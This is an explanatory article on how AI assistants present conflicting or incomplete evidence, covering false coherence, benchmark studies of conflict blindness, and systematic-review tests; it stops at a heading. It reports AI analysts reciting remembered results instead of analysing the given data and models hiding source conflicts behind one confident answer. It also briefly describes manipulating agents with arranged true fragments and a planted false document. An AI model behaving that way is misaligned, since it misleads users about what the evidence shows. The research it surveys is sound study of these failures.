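# How AI assistants should present messy, contested or incomplete evidence

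## What makes evidence messy, and what is false coherence?

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. People now ask it questions they once took to a doctor or a librarian, and the evidence on many of those questions is messy. For example, trials of the same drug may disagree, or an archive may have lost ten years of its records. An assistant can report these problems or hide them with a tidy story. An account has false coherence when it is more orderly, definite or complete than the evidence behind it.

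People make this mistake too. In January 2023 Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research, updated its review of physical measures against respiratory viruses. Systematic reviews follow a preset method for finding, judging and combining all the relevant studies. Many commentators said the update showed that masks don't work. In Cochrane's *Statement on 'Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses' review* (2023), the editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, called this reading inaccurate and misleading. The trials had tested campaigns to promote mask-wearing. In the community trial that carried the most weight, 42.3% of people in the campaign group wore masks, against 13.3% in the comparison group. The results on the campaigns were inconclusive, and the review could not address whether wearing a mask protects anyone. Soares-Weiser also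 apologised for the wording of the review's plain-language summary, which had left room for the mistake. Cochrane asked the review's authors for a rewording, then dropped the request in June 2024.

### Kinds of disorder

Evidence can be messy for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. Sometimes the reason is chance. Two sets of ten fair coin tosses will probably produce different numbers of heads, and small studies of one treatment differ in the same way. The remedy is to combine them. Reviewers use the word "heterogeneity" only for differences beyond what chance would produce. Combining studies does not help when they measured different things. Suppose one study of a mattress counts the hours its owners sleep, and another asks them how rested they feel. If the hours do not change but the owners feel more rested, the studies do not contradict each other, and an average of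 the two results would be meaningless.

Sources also go out of date, like last year's bus timetable, which was correct when the company printed it. *ECON* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2024), a study of how language models handle conflicting documents, includes two passages on how long a British prime minister serves. One gives five years, citing the Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011, and the other gives no fixed term. Parliament repealed that Act in 2022, so a reader who knows the dates has much less of a conflict to resolve. Dates do not help with a source that was unreliable from the start, such as a shop's praise for a kettle it sells. Wording alone may not reveal a bad source either. *ECON* also includes a sentence naming the winner of a television modelling contest and a copy with another name swapped in, and nothing in the style of the two versions shows which is right.

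Missing evidence is harder to notice than conflicting evidence because nothing in the text shows that it is missing. A family historian who finds that fire destroyed the parish register at least knows what she lacks, but a reader of published trials may never realize that some trials were not run.

In other cases the question is ambiguous. "Who was the president of the United States?" has dozens of right answers unless the asker gives a date. Cheng and colleagues had people check 200 pairs of passages that a program had labelled as conflicting or not. The labels were right 92% of the time, and ambiguous questions were the main cause of the errors.

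Some disputes concern values. Two neighbours can agree exactly on how much traffic a street carries and still disagree about whether the town should close it, and counting more cars will not settle the disagreement. An assistant that treats a factual question as a dispute over values risks false balance, which means giving two positions equal weight when the evidence for them is unequal.

Most hard questions have several of these problems at once. The mask trials, for example, had measured something other than what the public wanted to know, and there were few trials that could have answered the public's question.

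### No evidence of an effect, and evidence of no effect

The retelling of the mask review also rested on a confusion that statisticians have complained about for decades. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) objected to calling a trial "negative" when it finds no statistically significant difference between two treatments. Usually such a trial has only failed to show a difference. To show that any difference is too small to matter, the trial would have to be precise enough to rule out a larger one.

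A confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, helps distinguish evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence. A narrow interval around zero is evidence of no effect if it excludes any effect that would matter to a patient. If the interval is wide enough to contain both zero and a large benefit, it is not evidence either way. Altman and Bland give the example of a trial comparing two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins, octreotide and sclerotherapy. The investigators calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but had only 100, which gave them a 5% chance of detecting a worthwhile difference if one existed. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their interval allowed for cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart.

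The opposite happened with streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Five of 24 trials had found a statistically significant benefit, so anyone who counted each trial as a vote would have found 19 against the drug. Together, the trials showed a highly significant 22% reduction in deaths. Most had been too small to detect this reduction alone, which, according to Altman and Bland, long delayed recognition of the drug's value.

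An assistant can repeat either error in one smooth sentence. "Studies have found no difference between the two treatments" is literally true of the octreotide trial, but a patient will take it to mean that the choice does not matter.

### Same data, different answers

Better data may not remove all the disorder in evidence, because small samples and poor records may not be its only causes. Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) tested something close to this idea in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*. They gave 29 teams, with 61 analysts in all, the same file and the same question: do football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones? The file covered 2,053 players from the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain, and the 3,147 referees they had met in their careers. Two people who did not know the research question had rated the players'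 skin tone from photographs, where these existed. The teams chose their own methods, commented on one another's plans before they knew one another's results, and could then revise.

Their common measure was the odds ratio, the odds of a red card for the darkest-skinned players divided by the odds for the lightest-skinned. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The estimates ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found significantly higher odds for the darkest-skinned players, and the other nine found no significant difference in either direction.

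That range slightly overstates the disagreement. The estimate of 2.93 had an interval from 0.11 to 78.66, so it carried almost no information, and 24 of the 29 estimates lay between 1.02 and 1.48. So the teams mostly agreed that any effect was modest. They disagreed about whether they had found one, and that is the question a newspaper or an assistant would answer in its first sentence.

The teams disagreed because they made different, defensible choices. They used 21 different combinations of control variables. Some adjusted for a player's club and league, which may be why several of them found no significant effect. Others objected that the data recorded clubs and leagues at only one point in time, while the red cards came from whole careers. Neither the teams' expertise nor the ratings analysts gave one another's methods explained the spread in results. A significant effect was found by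 78% of the more expert teams and 68% of the rest, and the estimates varied about as much in both groups.

The football data had flaws, as the argument over clubs shows, but every team worked with the same ones. Similar disagreement also appeared across a broader sample of studies, which helps answer the fair suspicion that the organisers had picked an unusually ambiguous question. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and their colleagues drew a stratified random sample of 100 published studies and had at least five analysts rework one claim from each. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. All the reanalysts upheld the original claim in only 34 of the 100 cases. Claims from experiments did better than claims from observational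 data, but fewer than half of the experimental claims survived every reanalysis.

Researchers dispute why analysts reach different conclusions from the same data. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Of the teams' 89 conclusions, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it, and 12 were that the data could not test it. Neither the researchers' skill nor their prior attitudes explained much of the variation. But *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports that researchers' views on immigration did tend to match what they concluded from the same data. In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, Engzell (2023) argued that the teams had tested several hypotheses under one name, because they could choose between measures of immigration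 and the outcomes ranged from pensions to housing. In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) welcomed the call for sharper hypotheses but answered that social scientists commonly have to work with a loosely worded hypothesis and a plausible dataset. Both arguments can be right. Some of the apparent disagreement arose because teams were testing different hypotheses, so a careful summary would separate the outcomes before declaring that the teams disagreed.

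AI assistants now run such analyses themselves, and their results vary too. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran AI analysts nearly 5,000 times on three datasets, including the football data, and used another model to screen out invalid work. Even among the runs that passed, conclusions often flipped from one run to the next. They shifted modestly when the analyst was told beforehand that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible, and much more when it was told to look for support. A user who asks for one analysis and gets one confident answer therefore sees only one of the results the assistant could have produced from the same data.

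### What the model remembers and what the evidence supports

Another uncertainty is specific to AI assistants and comes from how developers build them. An assistant is built around a large language model, which produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In pretraining, developers have the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers, the parameters, to improve its predictions. The parameters retain traces of facts, usually without a dependable record of where the facts came from or how good the source was. Preference training then adjusts the model towards answers that human or machine raters prefer, often using scores from a reward model trained to predict those preferences. Developers also train models on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and programming. When a user asks a question, the assistant may use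 retrieval, in which software fetches documents and adds their text to the model's input alongside the question. A deep research agent searches many sources over many steps and writes a report. In either case, the answer can draw on both the documents and the parameters, and readers may not be able to tell from the wording which one a claim came from.

A model may therefore be uncertain about something that the evidence settles. For example, a minor painter's birth date may be recorded in a town register but barely represented in the model's parameters. A model can also be rightly confident that the evidence is inconclusive, as with the mask trials. Saying "I'm not sure" in both cases hides the difference. A search would settle the painter's date but would not make the mask trials conclusive. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the statements prove true, is also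 separate from how settled the evidence is. A well-calibrated model can assign 99% confidence to the statement that nobody knows the answer to a question.

AI models may also answer from memory instead of from the evidence. In pilot runs, some of Bertran and colleagues' AI analysts recited the published football result without analysing the file they had been given. Cheng and colleagues gave two Claude 3 models questions with contradictory passages and checked whether each model already had an answer that matched one of the passages. The larger model openly settled the contradiction from its own knowledge in 10.9% of cases when it had such an answer, and in 4.2% when it did not. There were only 120 questions, so these percentages represent a handful of answers, and the models date from early 2024. The results illustrate the hazard but are weak evidence of how common it is now.

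### Three forms of false coherence

The football study can illustrate each main form of false coherence. A single clean narrative leaves out whatever doesn't fit. It might say "An analysis of thousands of players shows that referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players" without mentioning the nine teams that found no significant difference. An overconfident synthesis may mention every team but still draw a stronger conclusion than their results support, for instance that dark skin raises the odds of a red card by 31%, which treats the median of 29 disputed estimates as a measurement.

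An invented mechanism adds a cause that nobody has established. Here the obvious candidate is that referees are prejudiced, but the data could only show an association, not identify its cause. When Silberzahn and colleagues asked the analysts at the end what they believed, 78% agreed that the effect is positive and its mechanism unknown, more than agreed with any other statement. Referee bias scored 3.37 on a scale from 1 to 7, below the midpoint, while unrecorded factors, such as the players' own behaviour, scored 4.21.

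False coherence occurs when statements that are each supported together imply a claim that is not. It differs from a plain factual error, such as dating the football study to 2016, which anyone can correct by looking at the title page. Suppose an assistant writes, "Most of the teams found that players with darker skin received more red cards. Referees often have to judge whether a foul was deliberate. Psychologists have found that people tend to interpret ambiguous behaviour in line with their existing attitudes." Silberzahn and colleagues' article supports all three sentences, so a checker who split the passage into atomic claims, the smallest statements that can be checked separately, would pass them all. A reader will still come away believing that prejudice explains the cards, although none of the sentences says so and the article does not support it.

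Language models also draw unsupported conclusions from true fragments. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes an attack in which one party arranges true fragments so that a model supplies the missing inference and accepts a claim that the fragments do not establish. Majority votes among models, and a further model acting as judge, still let through a substantial share of the unsupported claims. Similar patterns appeared even when nobody had selected the fragments to mislead.

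A definite answer can still be justified. The 24 trials that Altman and Bland describe, taken together, strongly support the claim that "streptokinase reduces deaths after a heart attack", though 19 of them failed to show it individually. An assistant that replied that the studies conflict would mistake chance variation for a real dispute and leave the patient worse informed than if it had simply stated the claim.

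## What do assistants do when their sources contradict each other?

An assistant that searches the web often retrieves pages that disagree. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) found in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* that as many as 25% of unambiguous questions led to conflicting pages in Google Search. It is hard to judge how an assistant should have handled such pages, so many researchers choose the documents themselves. They then know where the documents conflict and can change one feature at a time, such as the order.

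How an assistant should answer depends on the kind of conflict. If a researcher has planted a false record among true ones, a good assistant works out which one is false. If the documents give no reason to prefer either answer, or informed people disagree about the question, an assistant that picks a side hides uncertainty or disagreement that the user needed to know about.

### One answer out of three

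Kurfalı and Östling (2025), in *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, adapted a common test in which a model has to find one sentence hidden in a long text. They hid three incompatible sentences instead. In one version, about 5,000 words of Wikipedia articles included three sentences that each named a different capital of Xaltruvia: Fyrundell, Zequarith and Dralveth. The names are invented, so no model could have learned the answer in training, and the only accurate reply is that the text gives three different capitals.

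Across ten models, 82.6% of answers gave one name without mentioning the others. Another 14.2% gave more than one name, and 3.1% declined to answer or expressed uncertainty. The share of single answers ranged from 64.6% for Qwen2.5-32B to 98.2% for Gemma 2 9B. Kurfalı and Östling conclude that models almost always fail to signal uncertainty, but in their pilot run of 50 texts, two larger models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, consistently identified the contradiction and typically refused to choose. Kurfalı and Östling left both out of the main experiment, partly to save money, so the 82.6% comes from the weaker models of the time.

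*Conflict Blindness*, a later talk by Kurfalı (2026), named this habit. A model shows conflict blindness when it receives incompatible evidence and gives a single answer without disclosing the conflict. Unlike a hallucination, the answer has support in the documents. A reader who checks "the capital is Zequarith" against the text will find a sentence that says exactly that, and may not look for one that contradicts it.

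Newer models also often give one answer when their sources support two. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, Östling and Kurfalı (2026) added two contradictory sentences to collections of news articles. For example, the sentences named different people as the original singer of an invented band. In collections of about 1,000 words, GPT-5.2 gave both names in only 2 of 3,000 queries. When Östling and Kurfalı removed the instruction "Answer with only the full name" from the end of the question, it gave both names 1,113 times. The instruction therefore explains much of the omission, but even without it, the model left out one of the names in 63% of queries.

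Östling and Kurfalı also set the models to do as little step-by-step reasoning as possible before answering, and they warn that the results may not hold at higher settings. They cite work by Lovering and colleagues in which leading models found about 60% of planted contradictions when told to look for them. That is far better than 2 in 3,000, but few users will think to ask for such a check.

*WikiContradict* (2024) collected 253 real contradictions from Wikipedia, which are a less artificial case than invented singers. In one of its tests, human judges rated 54.2% of Llama 3 70B's answers and 12.5% of GPT-4's as correct, and nearly all the rest as partially correct. The models are old, but the result shows that the habit also occurs with real contradictions.

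### What decides which source wins

In the texts about Xaltruvia, repetition had the most consistent effect on which single answer a model favoured. Including a sentence five times instead of once multiplied the odds that a model would favour its answer by between 2.3 and 63, depending on the model. These factors are rough. For Llama 3.3 70B, Kurfalı and Östling got 2.3 from the probabilities the model assigned to the three names, but 138 from the answers it wrote. Position also mattered, but in different directions for different models. The names themselves had an effect too. On the geography questions, Llama 3.1 8B's odds of choosing Zequarith were about a twelfth of its odds of choosing Dralveth.

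Repetition can be a reasonable guide when the statements come from independent sources, but copies should add no weight. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tested whether models make this distinction, using GroupQA, a set of 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions and 15,058 web documents. Each model first answered without documents, then saw documents that all opposed its answer. These were either from different web pages or paraphrases of a single page. All four models changed their answers more often when they saw the paraphrases. Llama 3.1 70B did so on 69.8% of questions, compared with 62.9% for different pages, and a Gemini 2.5 model did so on 75.6%, compared with 63.7%.

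Every document in that experiment argued for the same side. When Naphade started with one document on each side and then added more, the models changed their answers less often. Llama 3.1 70B now responded more to different pages than to paraphrases, although some smaller models still did the opposite. Naphade's conclusion that models follow repetition is therefore better supported for one-sided search results than for mixed ones. Naphade had also removed the web addresses and dates, which left the models little to judge a source by, though a careful reader would still notice the repeated argument.

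When asked which answer each document supported, the models recognised that the documents disagreed 89.8% of the time. They were much worse at explaining their own choices. Naphade asked Llama 3.1 70B which document's removal would change its answer most, then removed the documents one at a time to check. The model named the right document for 26% of the questions, compared with about 11% for guessing. This gives users reason not to put much weight on an assistant's account of which source persuaded it.

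The order of the documents matters too. In GroupQA the effect was small: Llama 3.1 70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer if the document supporting that answer came first. *When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) found a larger effect with HealthContradict, a set of 920 yes-or-no health questions, each paired with one web document that supports the correct answer and one that contradicts it. The study tested six small open models (4 to 14 billion parameters). With no documents, the models answered 82.4% of the questions correctly on average. The correct document alone raised this to 91.6%, and the incorrect one alone lowered it to 42.5%. With both documents, the models scored 82.5% when the correct one came first and 71.4% when it came second.

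Reversing the order of the two documents changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of each model's answers. All six models did better with the correct document first, but the gap ranged from 19.3 percentage points for Phi-4 to 2.1 for Qwen3.5-9B, which is small enough to be chance. Even a small model, then, need not show a strong order effect. Search engines may rank pages for reasons that have little to do with accuracy, so the ranking could determine how the other five models answer a medical question.

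The language of a source can also affect which source an assistant follows. Östling and Kurfalı wrote their two conflicting sentences in different languages and then swapped the languages. In at least 90% of cases, language did not decide the answer. When it did, models strongly disfavoured the Russian sentence, although they had no such trouble finding a name when the whole collection was in Russian. Many models also favoured the sentence in the language of the question, so two people who ask about the same documents in different languages may get different answers.

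### Does conflict make a model less confident?

When sources contradict each other, a model that picks a side does not always become less certain of its answer. Han and colleagues measured certainty by comparing the probabilities that a model assigned to "yes" and "no". When they added an incorrect document to a correct one, all six models became less certain. But when they started with the incorrect document and placed the correct one before it, four of the six became more certain, even though the two documents contradicted each other.

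Average confidence rose only slightly, by 0.7 to 2.5 percentage points. This may be because the models had answered most of the questions correctly from memory, so the new document often agreed with what they had already learned, and they followed it. Their confidence seems to have depended more on which document they followed than on whether the documents conflicted. In one case, Qwen3-8B was asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol. It answered yes with almost complete certainty when the correct document came first, and no, again with almost complete certainty, when the same two documents were swapped.

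Han and colleagues scored only the words "yes" and "no", and they switched off the reasoning mode of the two models that use one by default, so no model could reply that the documents disagreed. They caught more of the errors by training a separate program to predict when a model would be confidently wrong. They then let the models answer only about half of the questions, the ones that seemed most likely to be answered correctly. When the incorrect document came first, choosing those questions with the program's help gave accuracy 10.4 points higher than choosing them by confidence alone. However, they trained the program separately for each arrangement of documents, and in real use the arrangement would be unknown.

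Incomplete evidence causes a related problem. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, altered the passages that accompany a set of exam questions and asked models to state how confident they were in their answers. These are GPT-4o's results on 200 science questions:

| What the model received | Stated confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No passage | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| The original passage | 98.6% | 91.5% |
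| The original with contradicting sentences added | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| About half of the original sentences | 94.8% | 82.0% |
| Every sentence replaced by a conflicting one | 87.5% | 67.5% |

When half of the passage was missing, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 9.5 percentage points, but its confidence fell by only 3.8. Adding contradictions hardly changed either figure. This stability is defensible here because the questions, such as which part of an animal cell turns food into energy, have textbook answers, and the model could discard the false sentences. The result does not show how a model would behave on a question that textbooks leave open. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these figures are weak evidence about current models.

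### One false document

A deep research agent chooses its own searches, so a false document can affect both what the agent concludes and what it looks for next. *DRNoise* (2026) measures this with 100 tasks. Each has one correct answer that no single document states, so the agent has to work it out from records. One task asks for the supplier whose safety certification was still valid at the end of March 2024 and whose three deliveries that month all arrived on schedule. The records point to Brindle Components. Agents attempt every task both with only the true records and some background documents, and with a single false document added. For the supplier task, the false document is a short trade review that names Orison Fabrication.

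That one false document ruined most of the results. GPT-5.4 fell from 81.7% correct to 15.7%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash from 96.3% to 26.0%. MiMo v2.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash both fell from above 80% to 1%. On the tasks that a model had solved without the false document, it gave the planted answer 73% to 98% of the time once the document was added.

Part of the problem was that GPT-5.4 usually stopped searching too soon. It found at least one true record in every task, but after the false document appeared, it made 4.5 searches on average instead of 7.1 and collected a complete chain of records in 16 tasks instead of 45. It could resolve the conflict, since it answered 91 of the 100 tasks correctly when it received all the records without having to search, even with the false document among them. In a few cases, it gave the false answer even though it had already retrieved a record that refuted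 it.

*DRNoise* uses a simple calculation to show why a bigger search budget may not help. Suppose it takes *m* steps to refute the false claim, and at each step the agent stops with probability *s* and accepts the claim. The probability that it completes every step is (1 − *s*)^*m*, so it gives the false answer with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)^*m*. With three steps and a 20% chance of stopping at each, that is 49%. Allowing 100 searches instead of ten doesn't change this probability, because an agent that accepts the false claim has already stopped searching.

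Instructions helped most when they described how the agent could be misled. In a single run with the false document present, GPT-5.4 solved 12 tasks. A general instruction to verify the evidence raised this to 28, while two prompts that specifically told the agent to distinguish summaries from the underlying records raised it to 67 and 64. Presenting the false claim as an anonymous forum post raised the score from 12 to 35, so the agent took some account of the source. Presenting it as an official audit report left the score at 12.

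*DRNoise* is a severe test because the only answer that any document states outright is false. On the open web, some page will often state the true answer too. When a report giving the correct answer replaced one of the chains of records, GPT-5.4 solved 63 tasks even though the false document was still there.

The tasks in *DRNoise* also reward an agent for choosing between its sources. The reply "the sources disagree about the supplier" would be accurate but incomplete, since the records settle the matter. GroupQA includes other questions, such as whether nuclear power is renewable. The answer depends partly on what "renewable" means, so checking the sources won't trace the disagreement to a clerical error. If developers trained an agent only on tasks like those in *DRNoise*, it might learn to assume that one source must be wrong whenever sources disagree.

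### Scoring how an answer treats a conflict

Many automatic fact-checkers split an answer into atomic claims and pass each claim that at least one document supports. They would give full marks to an answer that named one capital of Xaltruvia and left out the other two. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, designed a measure that also counts the documents on the other side. It has three steps:

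1. A language model splits the answer into atomic claims.
2. A language model compares each claim with each document separately and labels the document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it.
3. A program calculates two scores from the labels. The count score is the share of claims that have at least one supporting and at least one contradicting document. For the ratio score, the program divides the number of contradicting documents for each claim by the number of supporting and contradicting documents together, then averages the results over all claims.

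Lower is better for both scores. Suppose an assistant reads four articles about a new bus lane and writes, "The lane opened in May. It has made bus journeys faster. It has hurt local shops." The labels might come out like this:

| Claim | Supporting | Contradicting | Conflicted? | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lane opened in May | 4 | 0 | No | 0 |
| It has made bus journeys faster | 3 | 1 | Yes | 0.25 |
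| It has hurt local shops | 2 | 2 | Yes | 0.50 |

Two of the three claims are conflicted, so the count score is 0.67. The ratio score is the average of 0, 0.25 and 0.50, which is 0.25. The two scores can differ sharply. If all four articles contradicted a claim, its ratio would be 1, the worst possible, but it would not count as conflicted in the count score because no article supports it.

To check the labelling, Liu and colleagues assembled ConflictBench, a set of 2,293 claims with documents from five existing datasets. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method correctly decided whether a claim was conflicted 93.5% of the time. They found that 28 of the 50 errors they examined were faults in the datasets' own labels. The method is good at finding conflicts, but most of ConflictBench is planted falsehoods and ambiguous names. Only 434 of the claims come from questions on which web pages really differ,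 such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design. The check also covers only the labels, so it does not establish that higher-scoring answers are better.

### Asking for balance

The obvious remedy is to ask the assistant to be balanced. Liu and colleagues gave three models the documents for 100 of the disputed questions and asked for a three-paragraph report on each subject. The first of their three prompts did not mention conflict. The second included instructions to be cautious, consider all perspectives and acknowledge conflicts. The third included detailed rules, such as attributing information to its source and avoiding definite claims unless the sources agreed.

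The prompts barely changed the scores. GPT-5.4-Mini's count score improved from 0.513 with the plain prompt to 0.504 with the request for balance and 0.502 with the detailed rules. GPT-5.4-Nano improved by a similar amount. Qwen3-32B scored 0.539 with the plain prompt, improved to 0.520 with the request for balance, and did worse than both with the detailed rules, at 0.558. On average, around half of the claims in every set of reports were still conflicted.

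The measure may be partly responsible for the worse scores, so asking for balance may still be useful. Liu and colleagues suspect that the detailed rules led models to write sentences of the form "A reports X; B reports Y". A reader would call such a sentence balanced, but the first step of the method may split it into two claims, each supported by some documents and contradicted by others, which worsens the score. Liu and colleagues call the results suggestive because the differences are small and there were only 100 reports per prompt.

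The measure can also be too generous, because it counts a document as supporting a claim if the document supports any part of it. The rule has a good purpose, which is to reward sentences that mention exceptions, such as "most people should have the vaccine, but some people with severe allergies should not". But it would also reward "some say the bus lane has hurt local shops, and others say it has not". Every article supports half of that sentence, so if the first step keeps it whole, it could get a perfect score of zero. Yet the sentence doesn't tell the reader which articles had sales figures and which only quoted a shopkeeper. If one article out of 20 took the opposite view, the sentence would create false balance and could still score zero.

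Liu and colleagues compared their rule with a stricter one on 100 ConflictBench examples, and accuracy hardly changed, at 92% with partial support and 93% without. The worry remains, because ConflictBench consists largely of plain statements that take one side. A proper test would check whether the score distinguishes informative hedged sentences from empty ones. The measure also gives every document equal weight, so a conspiracy website counts as much as a reference work.

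### Feeding the conflict back to the model

ConflictScore may be more useful for warning models about conflicting evidence than for grading their answers. Liu and colleagues tested such warnings on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to tempt models into repeating common misconceptions. Each model chose between two answers using ten documents from Google Search, then received a report of any conflicts ConflictScore had found and answered again. Accuracy rose for all four models, from 84.9% to 89.0% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and by 1.0 to 2.4 percentage points for the others. Part of the gain came from telling the model to attend to the evidence. Compared with a prompt that did only this, the conflict report added 2.2 points for Gemini and about one point for the others. Some of that added gain may come from the second attempt, since models given the comparison prompt answered only once.

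The feedback corrected far more answers than it made wrong. Among the questions with detected conflicts, Gemini first answered 50 wrongly and 171 correctly. After the feedback, it corrected 37 of the wrong answers and changed five of the correct ones to wrong ones. In one successful case, the question was which university is the biggest "in the country". A model first chose the University of Phoenix, but after seeing that the documents used different definitions, it answered that the biggest university depends on the country.

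One of the failures concerned chewing gum in Singapore. According to TruthfulQA, only importing and selling it are illegal, and the model first gave that answer. After the conflict report highlighted several authoritative-looking pages stating that chewing gum is itself illegal, the model changed its answer to match them. The report showed that the sources disagreed, but the model still had no good way to tell which were reliable. When Liu and colleagues had one model, gpt-oss-20b, rate the documents' trustworthiness first, its accuracy rose only from 85.03% to 85.19%.

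## Do assistants reach the conclusions that expert reviewers reach?

Cochrane's reviewers often conclude that the evidence on a treatment is too weak to support an answer. This makes their reviews a useful test for assistants, because researchers can check whether a model agrees with the experts both when the evidence settles a question and when it doesn't. Two benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) use the reviews this way. In MedEvidence, models receive the studies that the reviewers used, while in SciConBench they must find the evidence themselves.

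### Working from the reviewers' own studies

Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, built MedEvidence from 100 Cochrane reviews. They turned the reviewers' findings into 284 questions, each asking whether some outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment than with another. A model read the relevant studies, explained its reasoning and chose one of five answers. Annotators had taken the correct answer from the review, using these rules:

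| Answer | What the reviewers had concluded |
|---|---|
| Higher | The treatment increases the outcome, or may increase it |
| Lower | The treatment reduces the outcome, or may reduce it |
| No difference | There is no difference, or no significant difference |
| Uncertain effect | Studies exist, but their results are too uncertain for a conclusion |
| Insufficient data | No study investigated the question, or none had enough data to analyse |

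DeepSeek V3 did best, with 62.4% of its answers correct, followed by GPT-4.1 with 60.4%. DeepSeek V3 scored only 32.4% without the studies, so it was not simply recalling the published reviews. Models with extra medical training did no better than the general models they came from, and usually did worse. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had no consistent advantage.

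The preprint by Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), which has the same title, covered 24 models. The published version adds only gpt-oss-120b, and DeepSeek V3 still has the highest score. All 25 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a weak guide to what assistants can do now.

In the published version, three clinicians from outside the project also answered questions, using the same material as the models and taking about ten minutes per question. They averaged 71.7%, and the lowest score was 65%. But each clinician answered only 20 questions, so one answer changed a score by five percentage points, and their lead over DeepSeek V3 could easily be smaller than it looks.

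### Why "uncertain effect" was the hardest answer

Every model did poorly on questions whose correct answer was "uncertain effect". The models did best when the answer was "higher" or "lower", and somewhat worse when it was "no difference" or "insufficient data". Even the more accurate models tended not to choose "uncertain effect", and they often confused it with "no difference", a mistake Altman and Bland wrote about in 1995.

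One question was whether more infections resulted from giving people who had been near a COVID-19 case at school daily tests so that they could keep attending, or from isolating them for ten days. The reviewers judged the effect uncertain because test results for staff were missing from many schools and the confidence interval was wide. All 24 models in the preprint got this wrong. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference", although the interval it quoted ran from 25% fewer symptomatic infections to 22% more. The full article was available, but the model's answer mentioned none of the reviewers' concerns.

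DeepSeek V3 sometimes identified weak evidence. On a question about a bowel disease in infants, it was the only model to give the correct answer, "uncertain effect". Its explanation was that the single trial had 87 infants and only two cases of the disease.

The questions were harder than necessary because the models had the full text of only 114 of the 329 articles and had to rely on abstracts for the rest. An abstract may leave out the flaws that made the reviewers doubtful, such as missing data.

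The answer key marks some justified uncertainty as wrong, because the annotators recorded "no significant difference" as "no difference". One question asked whether closing a hole in the heart with a device prevents more strokes than drugs do. None of the three trials found a significant difference in its main analysis, but one came close, and other analyses of that trial favoured the device. DeepSeek V3 answered "uncertain effect", which was defensible by Altman and Bland's reasoning but counted as wrong. This flaw in the key does not explain why models chose "uncertain effect" so rarely.

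### When no single study gives the right answer

DeepSeek V3 answered 92% of questions correctly when every study, taken alone, pointed to the reviewers' conclusion, and 41% when none did.

Reviewers can have two good reasons to reach a conclusion that none of their studies supports alone. The first is that small studies can show together what none of them shows separately. Polzak and colleagues give the example of untrained bystanders trying to revive someone whose heart has stopped. Three trials compared continuous chest compressions with compressions interrupted for rescue breaths, and none found a significant difference in survival. When the reviewers combined the trials, survival was 21% higher with continuous compressions, with a confidence interval from 1% to 46%. A model given the three similar results answered "no difference".

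The other reason is that reviewers may distrust a result. Two studies examined whether starting HIV treatment early raises the risk of an inflammatory reaction. One found no significant difference and the other a significantly higher risk, so a model answered "higher". The reviewers answered "uncertain effect" for two reasons. There were very few cases, and diagnosing the reaction is partly a matter of judgement, yet the people doing it knew which treatment each patient had received.

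The first case requires combining the studies' numbers, and the second requires asking how the researchers got them. An assistant can't do either just by reading each study's conclusion and choosing between them. In the answers that Polzak and colleagues reproduce, DeepSeek V3 usually described the studies one at a time and made no clear attempt to combine them.

Part of the gap between 92% and 41% comes from how agreement was measured, because DeepSeek V3 was also used to label which studies agreed with the reviewers. It answered each question from one study at a time, and a study counted as agreeing if that answer was correct. For questions with only one study, this is almost the same test as the main one. Two clinicians checked a sample of the labels and agreed with 74% of them. Other models also did better when more of the studies agreed with the reviewers, so the pattern is probably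 real, even if the size of the gap is not exact.

### Asking the model to grade the evidence

Perhaps the models could judge evidence, but the first prompt hadn't made clear that they should. Polzak and colleagues tested this with a second prompt that told the model it was the author of a Cochrane review. The model first summarised each article, recording the study type, the number and kind of patients, and a grade from a table that ranked types of evidence. It then answered the question from its summaries.

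The prompt helped the five weakest models, but several of the best ones got worse, and DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20%. Models still did better on questions where reviewers had rated the evidence as more certain, so the prompt did not fix their difficulty with weak evidence.

The prompt's design may partly explain the failure. The table ranked evidence mainly by type of study, with randomised trials near the top. That is little help with the school question, where the evidence was a randomised trial with missing data and a wide interval. The models also answered from summaries, which may have left out details they needed. This prompt failed in the experiment, but one that asked about missing data, small numbers and wide intervals might do better.

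Giving models three worked examples also had mixed results, raising GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 56.4% to 61.9% but lowering DeepSeek V3's from 62.4% to 57.5%.

### Finding the evidence as well

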